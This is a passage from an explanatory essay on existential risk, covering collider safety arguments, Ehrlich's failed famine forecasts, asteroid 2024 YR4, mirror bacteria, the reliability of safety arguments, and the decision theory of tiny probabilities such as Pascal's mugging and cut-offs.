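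Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, closed the gap. They first explained that the LHC can make black holes only if space has extra dimensions, and that such black holes should evaporate almost instantly. They then assumed that the black holes do not evaporate. Electrically charged ones would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, which have come to no harm. For neutral ones, they looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast ones.

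How quickly a trapped black hole grows depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its extra-dimensional form to its familiar one. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in a star. If the distance is below about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), a black hole would need longer than the solar system's lifetime to damage the Earth. If it is above about 15 ångströms, black holes produced by cosmic rays would have destroyed certain dense stars, but astronomers observe that these stars have survived for at least a billion years. The two ranges overlap, so the Earth is not in danger whatever the distance is.

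The evidence on strangelets also improved. Dedicated searches at Brookhaven and CERN had found none, according to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008). Ellis and colleagues added results from RHIC itself, where collisions had an effective temperature of about 1.6 trillion degrees. A strangelet would be about as likely to form there as an ice cube in a furnace, and still less likely to form at the LHC. The remaining risk is that these safety arguments contain a mistake, which *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) examines.

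### Overpopulation

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, became famous for *The Population Bomb*, a 1968 book he wrote with his wife Anne. He had already predicted disaster in a magazine article the year before. He expected vast famines between 1970 and 1985, and the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026) quotes his prediction that "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death."

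Famines in those years killed a few million people, about a hundredth of the number Paul Ehrlich had predicted. Particle.news' *Paul R. Ehrlich Dies at 93, Leaving a Polarizing Population Legacy* (2026) notes that the world's population rose from about 3.5 billion to 8.1 billion while famine deaths and rates of undernourishment fell. It credits the higher-yielding crops of the Green Revolution, more trade and faster emergency aid. Birth rates also fell. Moss (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich's Population Predictions Were Wrong. And Harmful*, contrasts Ehrlich's warnings with the very low fertility and shrinking workforces of countries such as Japan and South Korea.

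A more exact prediction reached its date last month. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to past population figures and found that it rose to infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, as DeGeurin (2026) recalled in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. Their formula was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t the year. It gives 6.9 billion for 2000, when the true figure was about 6.1 billion, so it did tolerably well for forty years. For 2020 it gives about 27 billion, more than three times the real number. A curve can fit the past closely and still leave out whatever will bend it, in this case the decision of billions of people to have smaller families.

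Ehrlich never accepted that events had refuted him, though he did say in Stanford Woods Institute's *Paul R. Ehrlich reflects on six decades of science* that he would now give some things in the book a different emphasis. Population Connection (2026), an organisation he co-founded, quotes his reply that humanity had not solved the population problem but "financed it with a credit card issued by the atmosphere". That may be a fair point about climate change, but it does not make his forecast of famine by 1985 correct. It is a different forecast and needs its own evidence.

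Overpopulation was never a strong candidate for causing human extinction. The alarm about it proved wrong, but even if 500 million people had starved in 1970, about 3.2 billion would have remained, and the shortage would have eased with fewer people to feed.

Ehrlich's false alarm about population also did considerable harm, although people sometimes say that the harm from a false alarm is negligible compared with extinction. *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026) says his overemphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies in some parts of the world. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, recalls his support for American help with coercive sterilisation in India.

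### Asteroids

There was good reason to think that a large asteroid could threaten humanity, so astronomers searched for them. In 1998 NASA aimed to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years. It reached that goal slightly late, and none of the large asteroids found so far is on course to hit the Earth in the next century.

The searches lowered the estimated risk for the coming century by showing where particular asteroids are heading. The average rate of strikes over millions of years is unchanged. Suppose large asteroids strike once in a million years on average, and astronomers show that 95% of them will miss for the next hundred years. If the undiscovered ones are no more dangerous than the rest, the risk for the century falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200,000. Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet in the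 next century at about 1 in 1,000,000, a figure Hear This Idea also lists. Some uncertainty remains over comets from the outer solar system, which can arrive with little warning.

The estimated probability of an asteroid impact can rise before falling to almost zero, as it did for asteroid 2024 YR4. Astronomers discovered it in December 2024 and soon found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. The estimated probability passed 1% in January 2025 and reached 3.1% on 18 February, a record for an object of its size. Within a week it was below 0.01%. The asteroid is about 60 metres wide, so it could have devastated a city but could not have threatened humanity. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs had more than four million times its volume.

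The rise and the collapse were both normal results of better measurements, though many people took the rise as a sign that the danger was growing and the collapse as a sign that the scientists had been wrong. If the asteroid will cross a line 1.3 million kilometres long, every point on the line is equally likely, and the Earth covers about 13,000 kilometres of it, the chance of a hit is 1%. If better measurements shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. If further measurements shorten the line so that the Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to zero. If the asteroid had been going to hit, the estimate would have risen in the same way at first and then continued to 100%. Of every 100 asteroids correctly given a 3% chance of hitting, about 97 should miss.

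### Mirror bacteria

The warning about mirror bacteria mentioned in the previous section came from 38 scientists, writing in *Science* in December 2024. They feared that natural predators, as well as immune defences, might fail to keep such bacteria in check. Some of them had hoped to build mirror cells themselves and gave up that ambition, which makes it harder to dismiss the warning as a bid for attention or funding.

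The evidence behind the warning is indirect. Biologists know how immune systems recognise ordinary microbes, and they have tested some mirror-image molecules, but nobody is known to have made a whole mirror bacterium. The signatories thought making one would take at least another decade. They asked researchers not to try without convincing evidence that it would be safe, but they supported work on mirror-image molecules that might be useful as medicines. Since then scientists have held conferences on where to draw the line between that work and attempts to make a mirror bacterium.

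In 2026 the threat from mirror bacteria is still speculative. No equivalent of the cosmic-ray argument can settle it, because biologists know of no mirror bacteria that ordinary life has ever had to live with, and nobody can safely make some to find out. Researchers can test parts of the mechanism, such as how immune cells respond to mirror molecules, and each result could help show whether the threat is genuine or merely apparent. Meanwhile, little is lost by not building the bacteria, since their main known benefits come from the molecules.

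### The argument from failed prophecies

People often respond to a new alarm by arguing that prophets have announced the end of the world for thousands of years and have been wrong every time, so the latest prophet is probably wrong too.

The argument has some force. People are evidently prone to predict the end of the world on poor evidence, so the bare fact that somebody has predicted it is weak evidence that it is coming. A simple way to put a number on this is Laplace's rule of succession, which applies to repeated trials whose true rate is unknown. After n failures and no successes, the rule gives the next trial a probability of

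1 / (n + 2).

If 100 prophecies have failed, the next has a 1 in 102 chance of coming true. That is low enough to ignore for most purposes, but far too high to ignore if the prophecy is that everyone will die.

The rule also ignores important differences between prophecies. Many of the oldest were religious, and Hear This Idea explains that a religious apocalypse is nearly the opposite of extinction, because a god brings it about for a reason and conscious life usually continues in another world. Ehrlich predicted famine, which would have left most people alive. The physicists who studied the collider danger most closely correctly predicted that nothing would happen, so anyone who counts that case as a failed prophecy is treating an expert success as evidence against expert judgement.

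None of the five alarms above is a case where specialists examined a route to extinction, concluded that it was likely, and then saw it fail to happen. The record provides plenty of evidence about alarms that fail under scrutiny but almost none about alarms that survive it.

Evidence about a particular threat can also outweigh a low starting probability. Laplace's rule gave 1 in 102. If researchers then find evidence that is 50 times as likely when the threat is genuine as when it is not, the odds rise from 1:101 to 50:101, a probability of about 33%. The history of failed prophecies is a reasonable place to begin, but it matters less as direct evidence comes in.

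If a prophecy of human extinction had ever come true, nobody would be left to record it. Anyone looking back will therefore find that all such prophecies failed, however dangerous the world has been, so their failure is weak evidence that humanity is safe. Statisticians call this an observer-selection effect, because the evidence reaches only observers whose existence is compatible with it.

If this reply were completely right, it would also invalidate the survival bound, since nobody could have observed a shorter human history that ended in extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much it weakens the bound. They supposed that people must pass some further step, such as inventing language or science, before they can study their own past. If this step takes a million years on average but human species typically die out after a thousand, the few that reach it in time must do so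 unusually early. They would look back on a history of about a thousand years, not 200,000. A long record is therefore evidence of a low risk, even though people had to survive to observe it.

The selection effect weakens the survival bound only slightly. In Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' simplest model, it raises the limits by less than a factor of two, however slow the step is. The effect becomes severe only if observers almost never arise early. In the extreme case, every human species must wait a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible, partly because some African communities made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

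The reply weakens arguments from short records more. The LHC has run for years without destroying the world, but this is poor evidence that it was safe to switch on, because nobody would have survived to observe the other result. The arguments from the Moon and the white dwarfs are much better, because people could have existed to see a ruined Moon or dense stars that kept exploding.

Some physicists have speculated that a violent enough collision could tip empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Ellis and colleagues answer that cosmic rays would have caused this long ago, and the universe is still here. This argument does need repair, because nobody could observe a universe in which the collapse had already reached them. The date of the Earth's formation provides evidence that avoids this problem. If such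 collapses were common, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, before a collapse arrived, but the Earth formed when the universe was already about nine billion years old. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an estimate, based on this reasoning, that such collapses happen less than once in a billion years.

Even where the observer-selection reply works, it shows only that survival is weaker evidence about whether the danger was real than people thought. It gives no reason to believe any particular prophecy, and a preacher who has named a date can use it just as well as a physicist who has done a calculation.

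It also doesn't protect predictions that survivors could have checked. If hundreds of millions of people had starved by 1985, billions would have been alive to see that Ehrlich was right, so his failure is ordinary evidence against his method. The earlier stages of an extinction forecast can be checked in the same way. If someone predicts that a disease will spread across three continents and then kill everyone, anybody can test whether it spreads across the three continents.

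Predictions of disaster can also fail because people heeded them. If nobody ever builds a mirror bacterium, people will eventually count the 2024 warning among the failed predictions, even if the danger was real. The asteroid searches could not have prevented a disaster in this way, since finding an asteroid does not move it. The calculations about the atmosphere could not have done so either, since the bombs went off anyway. Whether a failed prediction counts against its author depends on what would have happened if everyone had ignored it.

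## When can a threat safely be dismissed?

People can safely dismiss a threat when its probability stays low after they allow for mistakes in the reasoning behind the estimate. Safety reports rarely make that allowance. If physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the Earth, they have assumed that their theory, their model and their arithmetic are right. Ord and colleagues argue that such a figure is only the probability of disaster *given that the argument is sound*. The chance that an argument has a hidden flaw is usually far greater than one in a billion.

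Let X stand for "the catastrophe occurs" and A for "the argument is sound". Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

- P(X) is the overall probability of catastrophe, which is what people want to know.
- P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the figure in the report.
- P(A) is the probability that the argument is sound, and P(not A) the probability that it is flawed. They add up to 1.
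- P(X|not A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

In Ord and colleagues' example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and thinks that even in that case catastrophe would have only a one in 1,000 chance. The formula then gives

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001,

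or just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. A report that calls the catastrophe impossible hardly changes the answer. It sets P(X|A) to zero, but the one in a million remains.

The correction matters only when the reported probability is tiny and the stakes are enormous. Adding 0.001 percentage points doubles a risk of 0.001% but barely changes a risk of 10%. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths would justify another report, unlike the same extra chance of a house fire.

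### Errors of theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues look for flaws in an argument's theory, its model and its calculations. An astronomer who estimates whether an asteroid will hit the Earth takes a theory of gravity from Newton or Einstein. To build a model, she decides which planets to include and measures where everything is and how fast it is moving. Then she calculates the orbit. The theory and the model need not be exactly true, only accurate enough for the purpose. If T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate and C that the calculations are correct, then

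P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

With 99.9% for each factor, the chance of a flaw somewhere is about 1 in 330.

Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because his theory was incomplete. Nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. In Practical Ethics' *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, Ord adds that late nineteenth-century physicists would have calculated that lasers were impossible. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory but a bad model. They left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

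Small error rates add up over a long argument. One analysis put the risk of a dangerous strangelet from the RHIC collider at less than 2 in a billion per year, but its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

To estimate how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues looked at how often journals retract, or formally withdraw, published papers. About 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database had been retracted, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. To estimate how often calculations go wrong, they used drug errors in hospitals, where a wrong number can be fatal. Staff make some error in about 5% of administrations, and 15 to 40% of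 those errors concern the dose, so roughly 1 to 2% of doses are wrong. Ord and colleagues doubt that risk analysts, who have more time to check, are many orders of magnitude more reliable, and consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of error per simple calculation reasonable.

Retraction rates have since risen into the range the model suggested. *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* counts 6 retractions per 10,000 papers for 1999 to 2022, and *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (2025) cites an annual rate above 0.2% in 2022. But retractions are a poor measure of honest mistakes. Ord and colleagues relied on a study that attributed 62% of them to unintentional error. Retraction Watch's *Majority of retractions are due to misconduct* (2012) describes a later study of 2,047 retractions, which attributed 67.4% to misconduct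 and only 21.3% to error. At that share, an overall rate of 0.2% means journals retract about 1 paper in 2,300 for honest error.

Many mistakes never lead to a retraction. One careful reviewer read 51 mathematics papers, and the computer scientist Leslie Lamport judged in *Errors in Proofs* that a third of them contained an error. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* found at least one inconsistent result in half of 16,695 articles, and a gross inconsistency in 13%. People who look for errors make them too. Ord and colleagues cite a study that found flaws in about 11% of the statistical results it checked in two leading journals. *Error in statistical tests of error in statistical tests* (Jeng, 2006) showed that the study had itself misused a statistical test, though the mistake did not affect the 11% figure. *(Errors in statistical tests)3* (Phillips,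 MacLehose and Kaufman, 2008) then found fault with both papers.

P(not A) could therefore be anything from 1 in a few thousand to 1 in 3, depending on what counts as a flaw. Most flaws are harmless. For example, a paper with a misprinted number can still reach the right conclusion. If small slips count as flaws, P(X|not A) should therefore be lower.

### A second argument

A second argument that reaches the same conclusion on different grounds can greatly reduce the remaining doubt. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flaw in one doesn't make a flaw in the other more likely, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If disaster still has a 1 in 1,000 chance when both are flawed, the possibility of error adds one in a billion to the risk, compared with one in a million for a single argument.

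Two arguments are rarely completely independent, because they may rest on the same theory or the same measurements. If the second argument has a 1 in 10 chance of being flawed when the first is, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. The possibility of error then adds 1 in 10 million to the risk, a hundred times more than if the arguments were independent.

Ord and colleagues admire how Giddings and Mangano assessed the risk from black holes at the LHC, because each of their arguments covers the case in which the previous one fails. Ord and colleagues also recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that one team argue for danger while another makes an objective assessment. They think such methods could often make errors several orders of magnitude less likely.

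### Very low and very high estimates

When a report's figure is one in a billion, doubt about its argument should raise the estimate, because almost every other value is higher. For the same reason, doubt should lower an extremely high estimate. If a report puts the probability of disaster at 99.9999%, a reader who thinks it has a 10% chance of being flawed, and who would put the danger at 20% in that case, should settle on about 92%. The same correction applies to claims that AI would almost certainly end humanity, which a later section examines.

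The blogger Scott Alexander explains in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* that doubt about an argument moves an estimate back towards the prior. His example is a computer model that makes an election victory 99.9999999% certain. Someone who discovered a bug in the model, and knew nothing else about the election, would go back to about 50%. So a person who is 99% sure of an argument can let it lower the probability of a disaster by a factor of a hundred at most, however small the probability it gives. In a lottery with a billion players, though, Bob's chance of winning stays at one in a billion even if the draw may be rigged, because it is no more likely to be rigged for Bob than for anyone else.

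### Does the argument apply to everything?

Ord presented the argument at a conference in Oxford in July 2008, shortly before the LHC was due to start. Mangano, who had just spoken there about the collider's safety, objected furiously. According to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, he said that the same 1 in 1,000 estimate would fit anything at all. Ord replied that the analysis should apply only to experiments that threaten humanity's existence, and not to those whose results people can put right later. The magazine's reporter asked whether he could think of another such experiment, and Ord reluctantly said no. (The headline overstated his view. Ord later told the magazine that he put the chance of disaster at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000.)

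This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because anyone can assert that an ordinary act threatens humanity's existence. Ord and colleagues' paper has a better answer. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but nobody knows of a plausible mechanism by which it would. Not dropping the pencil therefore seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two possibilities cancel out. By contrast, physicists had described mechanisms by which a collider might destroy the world, though they thought none of them would work.

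The balance is less clear once the benefits of an experiment count too. Mangano told the same audience that "jeopardizing the future of scientific research would be a global catastrophe." If abandoning a collider could also lead to deaths, for instance by delaying a useful discovery, the comparison should include them. There would have to be a very large number of them to outweigh even a one in a million chance of killing everyone.

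### How likely is disaster if the argument is wrong?

Ord and colleagues call P(X|not A) the hardest term to estimate, and their result depends heavily on it. The table varies only that term, keeping their report's estimate of one in a billion and their 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw. Expected deaths are the overall probability multiplied by 6.5 billion, the world population they used.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster | Expected deaths |
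|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 | 650,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000,000 | 6,500 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 500,000,000 | 13 |

"Probing the Improbable" places the burden of proof on anyone who assigns a low value to P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and its safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. P(X|not A) would then have to be below 0.15%, and the paper calls it "overly bold" to go that low without a substantive argument. It concludes that the LHC safety report should not be the final word.

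There is reason to think many threats are unlikely even when a safety report about them is flawed. The flaw removes only one reason for thinking there is no danger, and the disaster usually still needs several unlikely things to be true at once. For a black hole from the LHC to destroy the Earth, space must have extra dimensions, the black hole must fail to evaporate, and it must grow quickly. If these conditions were independent and each had a 1 in 20 chance (an invented figure), the probability of all three would be 1 in 8,000, or about 0.01%. But a single misunderstanding about gravity could make two of the conditions true together, and then multiplying them gives too low a figure.

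Past mistakes provide mixed evidence. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* observes that when a mathematical proof turns out to be flawed, the claim is usually still true. The safety argument for RHIC ignored the observer-selection effect, and the collider ran for five years before anyone corrected this. The corrected estimate was still below one in a trillion per year. But at Castle Bravo, the reaction missing from the calculations made the bomb far more powerful than predicted. *Don't Worry* recalls an article from two years before the Manhattan Project whose author assured readers that nuclear chain reactions would fizzle out, as one had in a French experiment. Nuclear weapons proved this wrong, though no explosion has blown up the world.

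Another approach is to list the rival theories under which the disaster would happen. Ćirković (2012), in *Small Theories and Large Risks*, considers improbable theories that predict catastrophe with high probability. If such a theory predicts certain disaster and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true given that the safety argument fails, then P(X|not A) is at least 1 in 10,000. The list will leave out any theory that nobody has thought of.

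Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human reasoning, accepted the argument from the Oxford conference but not its figures. In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, on Read the Sequences, he complains that numbers "pulled out of thin air" make shaky reasoning seem authoritative. He would rather debate a general rule, such as whether to ban every physics experiment whose safety argument might be wrong. He is right that no further physics paper could remove this sort of doubt, though an independent one can reduce it. His complaint about the numbers is harder to answer, because a different guess in the first column of the table changes the expected deaths from 13 to 650,000.

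Ord and colleagues accept that their paper may be wrong. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is, and that the report's figure of 1 in a billion should be taken at face value, the overall estimate is still about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure. This answers doubts about their method but not about the numbers people put into it.

In *Unknown unknowns*, the philosopher Robert Crease (2016) distinguishes established probabilities, which rest on sound principles and observed frequencies, from "fictive" ones, which rest on untested assumptions, and calls it folly to act on fictive ones. He was replying to a writer who attacked the Large Hadron Collider without giving specifics. His criticism is fair against such attacks, but it goes too far as a general rule. Nobody has frequencies for something that has never happened, so the rule would also stop Crease from saying that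 a new experiment is probably safe.

Courts have faced this problem because opponents of the LHC sued to stop it. The legal scholar Eric Johnson argues in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) that the upper limit on the collider's risk depends mostly on the chance that its safety assessment is flawed. In *Uncertain Risks* (2021), he proposes that judges examine how reliable the assessment is instead of trying to settle the physics. For example, a judge can ask whether anyone outside the laboratory has repeated a calculation about neutron stars, even if the judge cannot follow it.

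## How likely must extinction be before a threat counts?

Even a probability that allows for mistakes doesn't settle whether anyone should act on it. Some people would act only once a disaster was nearly certain, or once scientists had proved that it could happen, while others would act on a one-in-a-million chance.

### The case for demanding proof

A government that prepares for a disaster that cannot happen wastes money that could have saved lives elsewhere. It may also do harm, as when alarm about overpopulation encouraged coercive sterilisation. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, use "response risk" to mean the danger that people will react to a feared catastrophe in ways that leave humanity worse off. They think researchers who study extinction are themselves at high risk of recommending such responses. Leaders who believed that humanity's survival was at stake might accept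 mass surveillance or start a war.

False alarms also reduce trust in later warnings. Suppose a cautious panel of scientists issues a warning only when it has strong proof. It misses half of all genuine threats, but people heed 90% of its warnings, so they respond to 45% of genuine threats. A bolder panel misses none, but it has raised so many false alarms that people heed only 20% of its warnings. With these invented figures, the cautious panel protects people from more than twice as many threats.

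The maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence is sound advice about what to believe, but people often have good reason to guard against things they do not believe will happen. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 1 in 10,000 that a newly proposed threat is genuine. To reach 95%, they would need evidence about 190,000 times as likely if the threat is genuine as if it is not, but to reach 1%, they would need evidence only about 100 times as likely.

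It is fair to demand strong evidence for a probability, high or low, but much less fair to demand that the probability be high. Astronomers had excellent evidence when they gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 a 3.1% chance of hitting the Earth, even though it was still likely to miss. If it had been ten kilometres wide, it would have been reckless to do nothing until a hit was nearly certain.

### Expected loss

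The expected loss of life from a threat is the probability of the disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. For extinction, that number is everyone now alive, about 8.2 billion:

- a one-in-a-million risk means 8,200 expected deaths;
- a 1 in 1,000 risk means 8.2 million.

An expected loss is an average over possible outcomes, so it does not predict how many people will die. With a one-in-a-million risk, there are 999,999 chances in a million that the threat kills nobody, and one that it kills everybody.

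These figures leave out everyone who might be born later, so people who think extinction is worse because it prevents future generations would put the loss much higher.

Whether a risk is worth reducing also depends on what the remedy costs and how well it works. Let p be the probability of extinction, f the fraction of that risk a measure would remove, N the number of people alive, v the amount society will spend to prevent one death, and C the cost of the measure. The measure is worth its cost if

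p × f × N × v > C.

Suppose society will spend $5 million to prevent a death, and a $1 billion programme would halve the risk of extinction. The programme is worthwhile if that risk is above about 1 in 20 million. If it cost $1 trillion, the risk would have to be above about 1 in 20,000. The probability at which a threat starts to count therefore depends on the cost of the response, so a very small risk can justify a cheap study without justifying an upheaval of the world economy.

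In *x-risk agnosticism*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell compares humanity to someone living near a nuclear power station. Chappell trusts that any given reactor has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing catastrophically in his lifetime, but he still wants it to have safety engineers. Because a global catastrophe would be far worse, he thinks society should spend something on preventing one unless it can estimate the risk at below perhaps one in a million. He also cites an argument by Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman that reducing such risks passes a cost-benefit test even if only people already alive count.

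Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt, although cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries only about a one-in-a-million risk of death. They suggest that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI, which is ten times the risk of dying on the 500-mile drive. If the catastrophe were extinction, that would be about $12,000 for each expected death prevented. However, the 1 in 100,000 is their own judgement, whereas the driving figures come from accident statistics.

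People wear seat belts to reduce a one-in-a-million risk, which shows that a risk that small can matter. But wearing one takes almost no effort, so the example doesn't show that anyone should make a large sacrifice to reduce such a risk.

Greaves and MacAskill also find the case less clear for individuals. If $1 billion reduces the risk by 1 in 100,000, one donor's $10,000 reduces it by one in ten billion, and people rarely base everyday decisions on chances that small. One exception might be wearing a seat belt for a single mile, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion. But a driver who covers 10,000 miles a year for 50 years runs a total risk of about 1 in 1,000, and could ignore all of it by considering one mile at a time, so it makes more sense to judge the habit as a whole. It is harder to say whether a donor can likewise count everyone else's donations, because the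 donor does not control what other people give.

### Pascal's mugging

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility theory the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends. Under this theory, people should choose the option with the highest expected value. This is awkward when the stakes are unlimited, because even a tiny probability can then justify action, and people may end up obeying whoever tells the most frightening story.

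Bostrom illustrated the problem in 2009 with a story about Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to use magic powers to repay him with 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is only a one in ten quadrillion chance that this is true. But

10¹⁸ days × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 days,

which is worth far more to him than the wallet, so he hands it over. If he had been more sceptical, the mugger could have named a bigger number.

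The story is based on Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it wise to believe in God. The standard reply is the many-gods objection: there might instead be a god who punishes believers and rewards doubters, and the size of the reward can't settle which god to bet on. Ord and colleagues' answer about the dropped pencil uses the same reasoning. The objection loses its force when there is evidence for one possibility and none for its opposite.

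Counting only people now alive also weakens the mugger's position, because he cannot raise the stakes beyond the deaths of all 8.2 billion of them. If he threatens to kill them all, a credence of one in a quadrillion amounts to 0.0000082 expected deaths. At $5 million a death, it would be worth paying him $41 to prevent that. At a credence of one in a quintillion, it would be worth 4 cents. If threats to future generations also count, the cap is far higher, since some estimates of the number of future people are as high as 10⁵⁰.

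Philosophers use *fanaticism* to mean the view that any certain benefit is worth giving up for a tiny chance of a sufficiently larger one. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving 1,000 lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, but whoever takes it will almost certainly save no one when they could have saved 1,000 people.

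Fanaticism is hard to reject because the alternatives have drawbacks too. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* retells a story in which the devil visits someone with a year to live. He offers ten happy years with a probability of 99.9%, and otherwise immediate death. He then offers 100 years at 99.9% of that probability, then 1,000 years, and so on, with the probability reduced by the same factor each time. Each trade looks excellent. After ten trades, the person has a 99% chance of ten billion years, but after 50,000 they have less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving.

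Anyone who wants to stop trading at some point has to refuse a trade that multiplies the reward by ten and barely lowers the odds. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe this as a choice between "recklessness" and "timidity". On a reckless theory, it is always right to keep trading. On a timid theory, there is a point after which no increase in the reward makes up for a minute loss of probability. Kosonen finds strong arguments on both sides and considers the debate unresolved.

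### Cut-offs

The simplest defence against the mugger is to treat every probability below some cut-off as zero. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues for doing this however large the stakes are, because people who always maximise expected utility can end up needlessly poor and close to death. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* gives the cut-offs that the eighteenth-century scholars Buffon and Condorcet proposed. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, gives those of Monton and the mathematician Émile Borel. The last column of the table shows how many expected deaths from an extinction threat each cut-off would allow people to ignore.

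| Proposed by | Ignore probabilities below | Expected deaths among 8.2 billion people at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | about 57,000 |
| Borel | 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,200 |
| Monton | 1 in 2,000,000,000,000,000 | 0.000004 |

Buffon chose his figure because it was the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day, which most people ignore. That is a poor guide to extinction, because the 56-year-old is ignoring a risk to only one life. The figure also depends on measuring the risk over a day. Over a year, the same risk adds up to about 3.6%, and many 56-year-olds take that seriously enough to buy life insurance. Monton's cut-off would exclude the mugger's threat but hardly any that scientists have seriously studied. He considers the choice of a cut-off "subjective within reason", but that does not help two people who have chosen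 different ones.

A cut-off can also give absurd results when every outcome is improbable. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, imagines a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some enormous number N. Each result has a probability of 1/(N + 2), so a strict cut-off discards them all. The game is then valued at nothing, even though the player can lose at most a dollar and will almost certainly win a fortune. Threats of extinction raise the same problem. If 1,000 undiscovered asteroids each have a 1 in 10 million chance of hitting the Earth, the chance that at least one hits is about 1 in 10,000. Someone who applied Borel's cut-off to each asteroid would ignore them all. Adding up similar dangers before applying the cut-off solves this case, but people then have to agree on which dangers are similar.

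Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* offers a better reason for ignoring some tiny probabilities, which is that the evidence is too coarse to support them. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a one in 10¹⁵ chance that the mugger is telling the truth from a one in 10²⁵ chance. Rethink Priorities argues that rounding such an arbitrary number to zero is sometimes reasonable. This does not apply to a small risk that is well measured, such as a one-in-a-million chance, calculated by astronomers, that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth. That risk deserves more attention than a much larger one that somebody has made up.

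### Chappell, Thorstad and the 1%

In 2025 Chappell and Thorstad disagreed publicly about how much a small credence can justify, in a debate over longtermism, the view that many of today's decisions matter most for their effect on the far future. Much of the case for longtermism depends on the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk of existential catastrophe is high now but will soon fall and stay low. If the risk stayed high, preventing one catastrophe would only gain humanity some time before the next. Thorstad had argued in 2022 that the hypothesis was probably false, and that this might undermine the overwhelming importance longtermists attach to reducing existential risk.

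Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, replied in October that "probably false" was not enough. He wrote that "even just a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is sufficient" to make the expected stakes high. Suppose a person is 99% sure of a theory on which preventing a catastrophe is worth 1 unit, and gives 1% to a theory on which it is worth a million. The expected value is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ 10,001.

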